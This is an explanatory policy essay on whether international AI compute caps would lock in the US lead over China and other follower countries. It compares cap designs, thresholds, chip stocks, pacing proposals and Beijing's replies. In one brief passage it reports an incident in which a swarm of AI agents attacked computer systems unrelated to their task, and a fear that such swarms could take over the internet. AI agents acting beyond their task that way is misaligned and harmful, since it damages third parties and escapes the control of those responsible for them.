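# Are AI Compute Caps Fair to Countries That Are Behind?

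## What is an AI compute cap, and whom would it bind?

An AI compute cap is a limit on the computing power, or compute, that anyone may use to train or run AI systems. Training is the long calculation that produces a model, and running is using that model to answer questions or do work. Most people who propose a cap want to prevent or delay AI systems that humans could not control. They want the cap to apply worldwide, because developers elsewhere could carry on if only one country had a limit. No global cap exists. The closest existing policy is export controls, which restrict the chips that other countries may buy but do not limit the exporting country's own use.

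Whether a cap would be fair depends a lot on where countries stand when it begins. An incumbent is a state or company that is at or near the front of AI development at that point. A follower is behind and wants to catch up, or at least to keep the option of doing so. Clearly, the United States is an incumbent and most countries are followers. China is a bit of both, because it is second in the world in AI but far behind the United States in chips.

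### Why limit compute?

Developers need algorithms, data, skilled people and chips. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hard to trace, but chips are physical objects that draw a lot of electricity. Engineers can also count the work chips do, in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues set out a plan for halting the largest training runs, with the amount of compute they use as the main trigger. They prefer this to testing models for dangerous abilities because tests cannot account for dangers that nobody has foreseen, whereas a limit on compute can take effect before a dangerous ability appears. They grant that compute is only an indirect proxy for risk.

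The other attraction is that few companies make the hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how an international agreement could be enforced, describes the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce that memory. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of sites could therefore follow every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre. These firms have their headquarters in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands, so most followers already depend on others being willing to sell to them, even without a cap.

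### Run, speed and total

Debates about caps often run together three limits that bind different people.

A per-run cap limits how much compute can be used to train any single AI model. It doesn't limit the number of training runs. Lee (2025), *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that the largest data center at the time could complete more than 20 runs a month at the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. A per-run cap also doesn't limit the compute used to run finished models. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks chips and training runs, puts that at roughly half of all the compute OpenAI used in 2025. A company with an enormous stock of chips could therefore keep all of them in use without exceeding a per-run cap.

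A speed cap limits the FLOP per second of a data centre. Writers often abbreviate speed as FLOPS and total work as FLOP, so the two are easy to confuse. A speed cap allows runs of any size but makes large ones slow, perhaps so slow that nobody would start one.

A total allowance caps the total AI compute, or the total number of AI chips, that a country or company may have or use. Of the three, only this one limits how much AI a country can have overall. The country caps that the United States drew up in 2025 were total allowances, though they applied to its customers and not to itself.

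Any of these caps can be uniform, meaning that the level is the same for everyone. For example, uniform rules might say that no training run can use more than 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), no data centre can be faster than 10^19 FLOP per second, or no country can have more than a million chips. The effects of these rules would differ greatly. The per-run cap would stop developers in California from training their next large model but would affect hardly anyone in Kenya. The million-chip allowance would require the United States to switch off more than nine tenths of its chips. The United States seems unlikely to agree to that, so a realistic total allowance would almost certainly vary from country to country.

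A differentiated allowance gives some states more room, or more time, than others. A country that is behind might get permission for one training run as large as those the leading countries have already done, a licence for one national data centre that exceeds the cap on computing speed, or a chip allowance in proportion to its population. Differentiation can also favour the leading countries, as it does under grandfathering, where negotiators set allowances by past use or let countries keep what they had before the rule began.

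A ratcheting cap rises or falls in steps, either on a schedule or after a review. A per-run cap might fall tenfold after each review. If a speed cap fell, operators would have to break up data centres that were legal the year before. A total allowance might rise by a fixed number of chips each year. A cap can combine ratcheting over time with differentiation between states. For example, every state might reach the same final level, but followers would have five more years to get there.

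One reason to expect per-run caps to keep falling is that algorithms improve, so the same FLOP trains a more capable model every year. A fixed cap therefore becomes looser in effect. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a standing panel of experts use broad tests of ability to revise the threshold, lowering it when a new model matches an older one with less compute.

### The proposed thresholds

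Four proposals give numerical thresholds. One is by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote another, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop it. The other two, both from 2025, are *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the figures and distinguish strict thresholds, above which an activity is prohibited, from lower ones that trigger licensing or monitoring.

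| Proposal | No training run above | Licence or monitoring from | No speed above | Licence or monitoring of hardware from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | – | 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^17 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^18 FLOP per second |

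The limit in the second row is less strict than its label suggests. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. The label "strict" comes from the later paper, which shares an author with theirs. Scher and colleagues add a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of an existing model. The thresholds do not include national chip allowances.

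The strictest and loosest of these per-run caps differ by a factor of a thousand, and the largest runs of 2026 have only just reached the top of the range. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, relays New York Times calculations that put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly an octillion operations, or 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI, in an undated overview of its databases, gives a lower figure for the largest known run, about 5 x 10^26 FLOP for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4. On either figure, a cap at 10^27 FLOP would have allowed every training run known outside the companies. But it could soon restrict the largest runs. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and another year of that growth would take the leading companies well above the cap.

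Scher and colleagues point out that a cap at 10^24 is below the compute used to train two well-known models that were not at the frontier: DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at about 4 x 10^24, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 x 10^24. Under their agreement, nobody could train a model like either one again. Most existing models would stay in use because the ban covers new training, which amounts to a form of grandfathering.

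### From FLOP to chips

Governments can count chips more easily than arithmetic operations, so it helps to convert amounts of compute into numbers of chips. The usual yardstick is the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Its peak speed is about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Training runs fall well short of that peak because chips wait for data from one another and sometimes fail. If a run gets 40% of the peak, each chip does about 4 x 10^14 useful FLOP per second.

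A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes

10^26 ÷ (4 x 10^14) = 2.5 x 10^11 chip-seconds,

and with 86,400 seconds in a day, that is about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could supply them with 29,000 chips for 100 days. It could also use 2,000 chips for four years, though by then both the chips and the method would be out of date. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs a hundredth as much, or about 1,000 chips for a month. A run of 10^27 needs ten times as much, or about 290,000 chips for 100 days.

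These figures are rough and depend on the assumed speed. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could halve the number of chips needed, and newer chips would reduce it further. For their own cost estimates, Scher and colleagues assume Nvidia's later B200 chip, 8-bit arithmetic and 50% of peak speed.

Even so, the conversion shows whom each cap would bind. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each. At that price, the hardware for a 10^24 run in a month would cost about $31 million, which a good university or a modest national programme could afford. The chips for a 10^26 run in 100 days would cost about $900 million, and those for a 10^27 run about $9 billion. So a cap at 10^27 would bind a few of the richest companies, while a cap at 10^24 would also bind nearly any middle power (a state with real economic or diplomatic weight, other than the United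 States and China) that wants a large model of its own.

Lower caps also require more intrusion into other countries' affairs. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres of about 10,000 H100s or more, and that detection gets much harder below that size. A thousand chips in an ordinary commercial building could break a 10^24 FLOP cap within weeks. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues propose forbidding anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. On the arithmetic above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the rule would be effective. But it would apply equally to OpenAI and to a laboratory in Nairobi with twenty chips.

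If the speed caps in the table apply to a single facility, either one would have made the incumbents dismantle or throttle what they had already built, whereas a 10^27 FLOP per-run cap would have let them carry on in 2026 much as they did. The lower cap, 10^19 FLOP per second, is the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s, and the higher, 10^20, is that of about 100,000. The data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. At the lower cap, again assuming 40% of peak speed, a 10^27 FLOP run would take about eight years.

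### Who has the compute now

Three kinds of estimate are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| What it measures | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where large AI clusters stand | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Where AI chips have ended up, from customs and production records | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Which companies own the chips | End of 2025 | over 70%, in five companies | just over 5% |

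The most quoted figures, those for clusters, come from Epoch AI and rest on partial data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the dataset, estimates that the dataset covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, but considers the overall distribution about right. The Chinese numbers are the weakest. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data, treats them as lower bounds because China discloses so little about its computing infrastructure.

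The second row, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, avoids that problem because it is based on shipments, and it includes the chips that China makes for itself. It leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), puts the European Union's share below 5% and reports no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Europe's large, publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to hold less computing power than New Carlisle.

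Ownership is a separate question from location. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and Google alone owns about a quarter. China's share is just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the middle estimate would raise China's share to about 9% of a world stock of some 20 million, close to the customs-based number. China's total, including those smuggled chips, would be about what OpenAI alone was using at the time.

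Whether compute is counted by location or by owner matters little for a per-run cap but a great deal for a national allowance. OpenAI's Stargate project includes a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. If the rule counted chips by territory, that site would use up the Emirates' allowance, although an American company decides what runs on much of it. If the rule counted by owner, American companies could use up the American allowance on foreign soil, and the host country would have allowance left over but perhaps no chips to use it on. Many middle powers now trying to attract foreign data centres would face that choice, because a country can host a lot of compute while controlling very little of it.

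States that are behind can object that a limit applied equally to all, or tightened over time, would lock in this distribution, since the incumbents would keep their models and most of their chips. Followers would lose the chance to catch up, while incumbents would forgo only further progress.

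## Does an equal cap protect the leaders or help others catch up?

Some equal caps would preserve the leaders' advantage, while others would let countries that are behind close part of the gap.

Suppose an incumbent has two million H100 chips, and its best model took 10^27 FLOP to train. A follower has 200,000 H100s, and its best model took 10^26. At the speeds assumed earlier, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 29 million chip-days, so the follower could match the incumbent's largest run in about 145 days if it used every chip it had. Suppose also that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability by two-thirds each year. That rate is plausible. CNAS, a Washington think tank, once estimated that the cost of training a model to a given ability falls about a thousandfold in five years, or nearly fourfold a year, though that includes cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms.

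The incumbent has advantages besides its best model: its algorithms, its access to the best chip factories, its revenue, and its chips, which it can use for experiments or for deployment (running finished models for users). A per-run cap doesn't take away any chips, so the incumbent keeps its advantages in factories, experiments and deployment under all five caps below. The caps differ only in how they affect its models, algorithms and revenue.

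### Five equal caps

| Per-run cap | Who gains | Incumbent's existing model | Its lead in algorithms | Its revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 x 10^27, above both | Follower | Soon matched | Survives if secret | Faces more competition |
| 10^26, model grandfathered | Incumbent, for about two years | Survives | Survives | Sheltered for about two years |
| 10^26, model withdrawn | Follower | Lost | Mostly survives | Falls |
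| 10^26, cut threefold a year, model grandfathered | Incumbent | Survives indefinitely | Survives and matters more | Sheltered indefinitely |
| 10^27, rising to 10^28 after a year | Incumbent | Gives way to a better one | Survives | Probably grows |

A cap at 2 x 10^27 limits neither side at first. If each side's largest run grows fivefold a year, the recent trend at the frontier, the incumbent reaches the cap in about five months and the follower in about 22. A run that size would take the follower 290 days on its present chips, so it could reach the cap without a much larger stock. Once both sides have reached the cap, their largest runs are the same size. The incumbent can still serve ten times as many users as the follower, but probably at lower prices, because its customers can switch to the follower.

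If the cap is lowered to 10^26 FLOP and the incumbent keeps its model, the follower is already at the limit, while the incumbent owns a model that nobody else may reproduce. The incumbent can sell access to that model, use it for research and use it to generate training data for smaller models. Followers fear this lock-in, but under a fixed cap it is temporary. After about two years of better algorithms, a new run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model as good as the old one, and the follower could train it legally.

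Forcing the incumbent to withdraw its model would remove the advantage at once. The incumbent would lose any income that depended on its best model, while the follower would lose nothing it already had. The incumbent would still have the knowledge it gained from building the model, and perhaps some smaller models trained on its outputs, unless the rule covered those as well. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because a model is a file and an inspector could not easily prove that every copy had been deleted.

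A cap that falls threefold a year is meant to hold ability constant while algorithms improve. If it starts at 10^26, it drops to about 3.3 x 10^25 after one year and 1.1 x 10^25 after two, and the best new model is never better than a 10^26 model today. If the incumbent keeps its old model, the follower can never match it, whereas under the fixed cap it could after two years. The follower may do even worse, because the schedule is based on the latest algorithms. A follower whose methods are a year out of date would get only a third as much from each permitted run, and the incumbent, with ten times the chips for experiments, is more likely to find new methods first.

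But the same ratchet helps the follower if it starts at 10^27. The largest permitted run takes 29 million chip-days in the first year, under ten million in the second and just over three million in the third, and each run would match the incumbent's existing model. A follower with up-to-date algorithms could reach the ceiling in 16 days on the chips it already has. So the effect of a falling cap depends on whether it starts above or below the best model already in use.

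A cap that rises quickly may not help the follower much. Suppose it goes from 10^27 to 10^28 after a year. Using all its chips, the incumbent could finish a 10^28 run in 145 days, while the follower would need four years. The incumbent would keep its full advantage, as it would with no cap, and the follower's main obstacle would be its supply of chips. If the follower is China, its complaint is as much about export controls as about the cap. A slower schedule would help the follower more. If the cap only doubled each year, the incumbent would have to hold back while the follower built up its chip supply.

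### Equal totals and equal percentages

A frozen total allowance is worse for followers than most of these. If each side may keep the chips it has but add no more, the ratio stays at ten to one for as long as the rule lasts. A per-run cap lets the follower buy or build more chips, and once it has enough for the largest permitted run, the incumbent cannot use its extra chips to train anything bigger. A freeze prevents this, because even a follower that learned to make excellent chips could not use them to expand.

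Equal percentage limits also preserve the ratio between the leaders and those behind. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes shifting AI companies' compute from capabilities R&D, which aims to make models more able, to serving customers and safety research. Auditors would check the companies' figures. The proposal's example company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities R&D and 19% for serving customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% limit on capabilities R&D, starting in January 2027, would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research.

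If both sides in the invented example cut the share of their chips used for capabilities R&D from 64% to 15%, the incumbent would have 300,000 chips left for that work and the follower 30,000. The incumbent would move nearly a million chips to other uses, and the follower fewer than 100,000. Larsen and Dean designed the rule to slow AI down, and it may well do that, but it would not reduce the incumbent's ten-to-one lead in chips for research or for deployment.

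Another option limits which models may do AI research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that American companies could be limited to models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If this rule applied worldwide, the incumbent couldn't use its newest models for research, but a follower whose own models were six months behind would have to use models equivalent to those the incumbent had fifteen months earlier. The follower would do better if it could rent the incumbent's older models.

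### Why a slowdown may cost the United States little

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the American advantage over China in AI compute at about nine to one, close to the ratio in the example. Pacing here means running frontier AI research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute used for it, while companies continue to deploy AI. Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, assumes that pacing is wise on safety grounds and asks whether the United States could do it without losing too much of its lead. Parrack thinks it could, because its lead in research is only a few months, while its lead in compute is several years.

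Part of the argument is that more compute makes research faster. A company with more chips can run more experiments at once and use more AI researchers. The returns diminish because research is hard to split into parallel jobs. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast, if their models were equally capable. On these estimates, research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. The American company could then match its rival's speed with less than a third of its chips. It could also use twice as much compute for research as its rival, go about 1.4 times as fast, and still have over 40% of its chips for safety, security and customers.

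The other part concerns deployment. Even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many of them, in offices, factories and the armed forces. Parrack regards nine as something of a floor. Say China has one unit of compute and the United States nine. If China puts half a unit into research and the Americans match it, they have 8.5 units left for deployment against China's half, or 17 times as much. (That assumes American companies *together* spend no more on research than China does. If three of them each matched it, the ratio would be 15.)

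Parrack adds that pacing might not be slower. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that delay. Pacing would also give companies time to protect their models from foreign spies.

Parrack considers three objections: China might pool its compute when American companies cannot, export controls might fail during the slowdown, and the United States might lose its lead by accident. The pooling objection seems serious because the nine-to-one ratio compares whole countries, while American companies compete with one another. China's total compute at the end of 2025 was about equal to OpenAI's, so a project that pooled all of it would have roughly matched OpenAI instead of being at a disadvantage of 3.5 to one.

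Export controls matter because they affect the ratio of American to Chinese compute. Current estimates of that ratio vary. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), puts it at roughly seven to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten to one. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a leading American developer, cites a study that expects about 11 to one if Washington tightens the controls.

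Smuggling has the opposite effect. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the cooling and networking, that is very roughly a million H100s, which is above Epoch AI's middle estimate for the end of 2025 but within its range. American policy is also unsettled. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them robustly, and expects something in between.

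China's own factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei makes 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes SMIC, China's main hope for advanced chipmaking, as still far behind TSMC in quality and in the share of chips that work. It predicts that catching up will take many years, largely because ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines are so complex. That is reassuring for Americans who want to slow down, but for a Chinese negotiator it means that a rule that relies on China building its own chips to catch up could leave the country behind for a long time.

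### The same argument from behind

A country that is behind could accept nearly every step of Parrack's argument and use it to oppose an equal limit. If the United States can accept pacing because it would still have nine times the AI workers, then a country that joined in would be agreeing to stay outnumbered. If American companies could slow down and still do research faster than Chinese ones, the country behind would not gain time to catch up. Parrack was writing about American security and did not propose a treaty, but a treaty that limited everyone's research by the same percentage would leave countries behind in the same way.

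Other American writing gives followers more reason for suspicion. Anthropic hopes that the United States and its allies can "lock in a 12-24 month lead", and argues that an advantage in compute leads to better algorithms and then to a durable lead in AI itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) published a call for democracies to build partnerships that would let them "collectively dominate the AI value chain". Neither was arguing for a compute cap; Anthropic wanted tighter export controls and action against copying, and the Carnegie paper proposed joint investment and safety research among allies. Still, a government reading these papers can reasonably ask whether an American proposal for a cap is also meant to protect the American lead. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, flatly predict that China will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in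 second place.

Money reinforces the compute advantage. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years. That compares four companies with one, but a fairer comparison would still show a gap. Wang adds that American companies' greater revenue and compute attract many of the world's best AI engineers, including many from China. None of the five per-run caps would stop that.

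The deployment advantage is less one-sided than nine to one suggests, because a chip's owner does not decide everything that runs on it. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that America's strength in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. A Chinese developer can therefore reach foreign customers without owning the hardware that serves them. American companies still earn the rental fees and can withdraw the service, so this helps a lagging country's developers more than it helps its government.

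### The incumbents' opposite complaint

Many Americans fear that a slowdown would give the advantage away. Leavy (2026) makes this complaint in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Marc Thiessen, a *Washington Post* columnist, opposes any freeze like those on nuclear weapons. In *The AI danger that matters most?* (2026), he quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who says that a country that falls behind in AI may never catch up. During the Cold War, the United States could answer a Soviet lead in missiles by building more missiles. But better AI helps to build the next AI, so whoever is ahead improves faster.

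Thiessen and Leavy object to a slowdown that would make the United States lose its lead, which is different from a cap that China also obeys. A cap on both countries would still let China catch up to the limit, but not overtake the United States. If Brose is right that a lost lead can't be recovered, countries that are already behind have the most to fear from waiting.

How long a pause the United States could afford depends on how far ahead it is. Most estimates from late 2026 are around six months:

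- Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, put the lead at about six months in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).
- Wang's figure in November was six to nine months.
- The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. It scores 162 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had first passed that score on 23 April, exactly six months earlier, as a commenter noted in reply to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*.

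The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports Moonshot's July claim that Kimi K3, that model's predecessor, was comparable to the best American models available. The later model's score makes this hard to believe.

The gap for open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, is about the same, because China's best known models are open. The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model* puts Chinese open models three to six months behind the best American ones, a lag that the Chinese company DeepSeek acknowledged when it released its V4 model. The article also gives a lag of about seven months, based on Epoch AI's broader estimates. All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. A security specialist interviewed by the Cipher Brief warns that China also has unreleased models, and the same is true of American companies.

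China is about six months behind in models with perhaps a ninth of the compute. A country can come close to the frontier by concentrating its chips on one good run, and Chinese researchers have invented important techniques of their own. But Anthropic says that Chinese companies have also kept up by getting round export controls and by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this dispute, since some of the answers come from its own models. If distillation does explain much of China's progress, a cap that seems to lock in the leaders' advantage might not hold anyone back. In the invented example, the follower could use answers from the incumbent's grandfathered model in its own 10^26 run, and might then match that model in much less than two years.

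Stealing a model would be an even quicker way to catch up. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" while other states can steal it overnight, and cites a 2024 RAND study on securing AI models to support the view that companies are not on course to keep out a determined state. A stolen copy would immediately end the incumbent's monopoly on its best model, but the thief would still have only a tenth as many chips to run it on.

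Open models help a much larger group of followers. A middle power that has never trained a large model can download one that is roughly six months behind the best, and under a fixed per-run cap it could eventually download one trained at the limit. It would need chips to run the model and would depend on foreign companies to keep publishing models. In May 2026, Anthropic thought Chinese companies were starting to keep their best models to themselves, though Moonshot released Kimi K3 openly two months later. Anthropic also objects that users can remove the safeguards from an open model, a misuse concern that would remain even if nobody were trying to catch up.

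This copying might make a slowdown safer for the incumbent. If Chinese companies learn largely from American models, slower American progress leaves them with less to learn from. Lifland and colleagues give this as a reason for the United States to start pacing on its own, and add that there would also be less worth stealing. The newsletter post *America First* notes a tension in the usual American position that China copies American models but would race ahead if America paused. It suggests measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones, and admits that the argument is speculation until someone does. China would probably slow down during an American pause but not stop. If so, the United States would lose part of its lead in a six-month pause, but very little in the one-month pause that Abu Baker gives as an example.

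An equal per-run cap could therefore justify both sides' complaints, because followers would catch up in the quality of their best models while incumbents kept most of the chips. Which loss is worse depends on whether advantage in AI comes more from the ability of a country's models or from how many it can run. Anthropic considers model ability the most important front in the competition, and on that view letting followers catch up would be a large concession. Parrack puts more weight on the number of AI workers a country can run, which would make the concession rather small. Parrack's view has some support, at least in military matters. According to The Cipher Brief, armed forces take years to turn new AI into an advantage on the battlefield, so a lead of a few months in models may count for almost nothing there.

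## What does China object to?

China objects mostly to American chip controls and American motives, and much less to a compute limit that would bind both countries. Many of its objections date from September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in one essay for the AI industry to slow down and for the United States to keep advanced chips from China.

### What Amodei asked for

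*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. The essay proposed putting outside evaluators inside each leading AI company, coordinating limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and then seeking coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei called for a slowdown, not a compute cap, and said that this did not mean halting training.

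Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also wanted Washington to keep powerful AI chips and chipmaking machines out of China, and to act against smuggling, distillation and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. He expected these measures to slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

Amodei's reasoning links the two requests. If American companies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, holding China back gives them more time for safety work. Amodei did not drop the chip controls after the Chinese replies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

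### The replies from Beijing

China's harshest official language was about distillation and came three days before the essay. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), called the accusation baseless and cited it as evidence that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony and a monopoly on computing power". The ministry argued that distillation is normal, that American companies do it to Chinese models, and that it helps poorer countries close the gap. It also objected to American companies' refusal to serve some countries, which is a complaint about access. Stan seems to be mistaken in presenting the hegemony charge as a reply to Amodei, since the wording is nearly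 the same as in the ministry's earlier statement.

China's foreign ministry replied to Amodei on 14 September. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest, according to the Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Guo called for all parties to work together, but in the quoted remarks he doesn't say whether AI should slow down. The Associated Press also describes an essay, published the day after Amodei's, in which a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

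The *Global Times*, a nationalistic state newspaper, went further by quoting a series of Chinese experts. They did not all make the same complaint.

Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology policy observer, objected in the Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) that Amodei asks for limits on China's chips, computing power and models while admitting that global pacing would need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University attributed the restrictions to Anthropic's business interests, since the company sells closed models and faces growing competition from open Chinese ones.

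Two others attacked the slowdown itself. The telecoms expert Ma Jihua told Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, that "when you are ahead and it gets harder to stay ahead," you want everybody else to slow down. Ma predicted that no company would slow down. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge.

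Ma's suspicion was reasonable in September, when the only step Anthropic had committed to taking alone was letting in the evaluators. But Ma and Li were also describing an American policy that did not exist. On the day Guo spoke, President Trump called the push for government to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Qi accounts for this by describing both American camps, those who want to slow down and those who refuse, as trying to contain China. That fits their stated aims, since both want to stay ahead. But it makes the accusation hard to disprove, because no American position on the speed of AI would count against it.

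*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) comes close to testing whether China objected to a slowdown itself or to the rhetoric and policies that accompanied it. In June and July, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies all said that safety might require a slower pace. Chinese media covered some of this, but the government made no official statement. It responded only in September, when a call for a slowdown came with an attack on the Chinese Communist Party and a plan to restrict China's chips. Sheehan and Zhuang conclude that the official replies were overwhelmingly about how Americans talk about China, and only lightly about pacing.

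The comparison isn't perfect, because Amodei's essay was also more detailed and got more attention, and Beijing's silence in July was not approval. Still, the comparison suggests that Beijing objected mainly to the chip controls and the hostility.

### Slowing down by different amounts

China has a better argument than the one about Amodei's motives. If the leading country asks everyone to slow down while denying its rival chips, it is asking the rival to slow down more than it would itself.

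Suppose that the United States is six months ahead, and that its companies agree to work at half their present speed. What happens to the lead depends on how fast China can go, as simple arithmetic shows:

| American speed | Chinese speed | The six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Half | Full | Gone after 12 months |
| Half | Three quarters | Gone after 24 months |
| Half | Half | Stays the same |
| Half | Two fifths | Grows to almost 11 months after four years |

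(The lead here is the amount of progress that separates the two countries, measured in months of work at today's speed.)

Only the last row fits Amodei's hope of a slowdown in which America's lead widens. For that to happen, American policy has to slow China, without its consent, by more than American companies slow themselves. The third step would bring China into an agreement once the gap had grown. If the agreement then held both countries to the same speed, it would preserve the larger gap.

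Amodei asked for a wider lead for only three to five years. But he expects AI to matter most geopolitically during those years, and Anthropic had argued in May that an advantage in compute leads to a durable lead in AI. If both claims are right, a country that is held back during that period may never catch up. That possibility makes the Chinese complaint serious even if Amodei is entirely sincere about safety.

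One reply to this objection is that American companies might refuse to slow down without the controls, and that a slowdown would reduce a danger that China shares. On this view, China gets something in return for falling further behind. That may be true, but China would have no say in whether the exchange was worth it, and it would have to rely on its rival's companies to use the extra time well.

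The other reply is that the lead itself is good. In the announcement of its May paper, Anthropic said that the United States and its allies must stay ahead because AI will soon be powerful enough to repress citizens at unprecedented scale and to shift the balance of power among nations. Somebody who accepts this can support the controls without claiming that they are fair to China, on the grounds that an unequal outcome is better than the alternative. Beijing can't accept that as the basis for a treaty, and a government that worries about American power may not either.

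By this arithmetic, China would lose from a slowdown combined with chip denial, but not necessarily from every shared limit. A fixed per-run cap without chip controls would let Chinese companies catch up in the quality of their best models, so it could help answer China's complaint.

### Equal rights in China's own documents

China had a position on these questions long before Amodei's essay. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, states that all countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI", regardless of their size, strength or social system. In it, China also opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, as well as exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development. Washington had first imposed its chip controls a year earlier, and they were plainly one of the targets.

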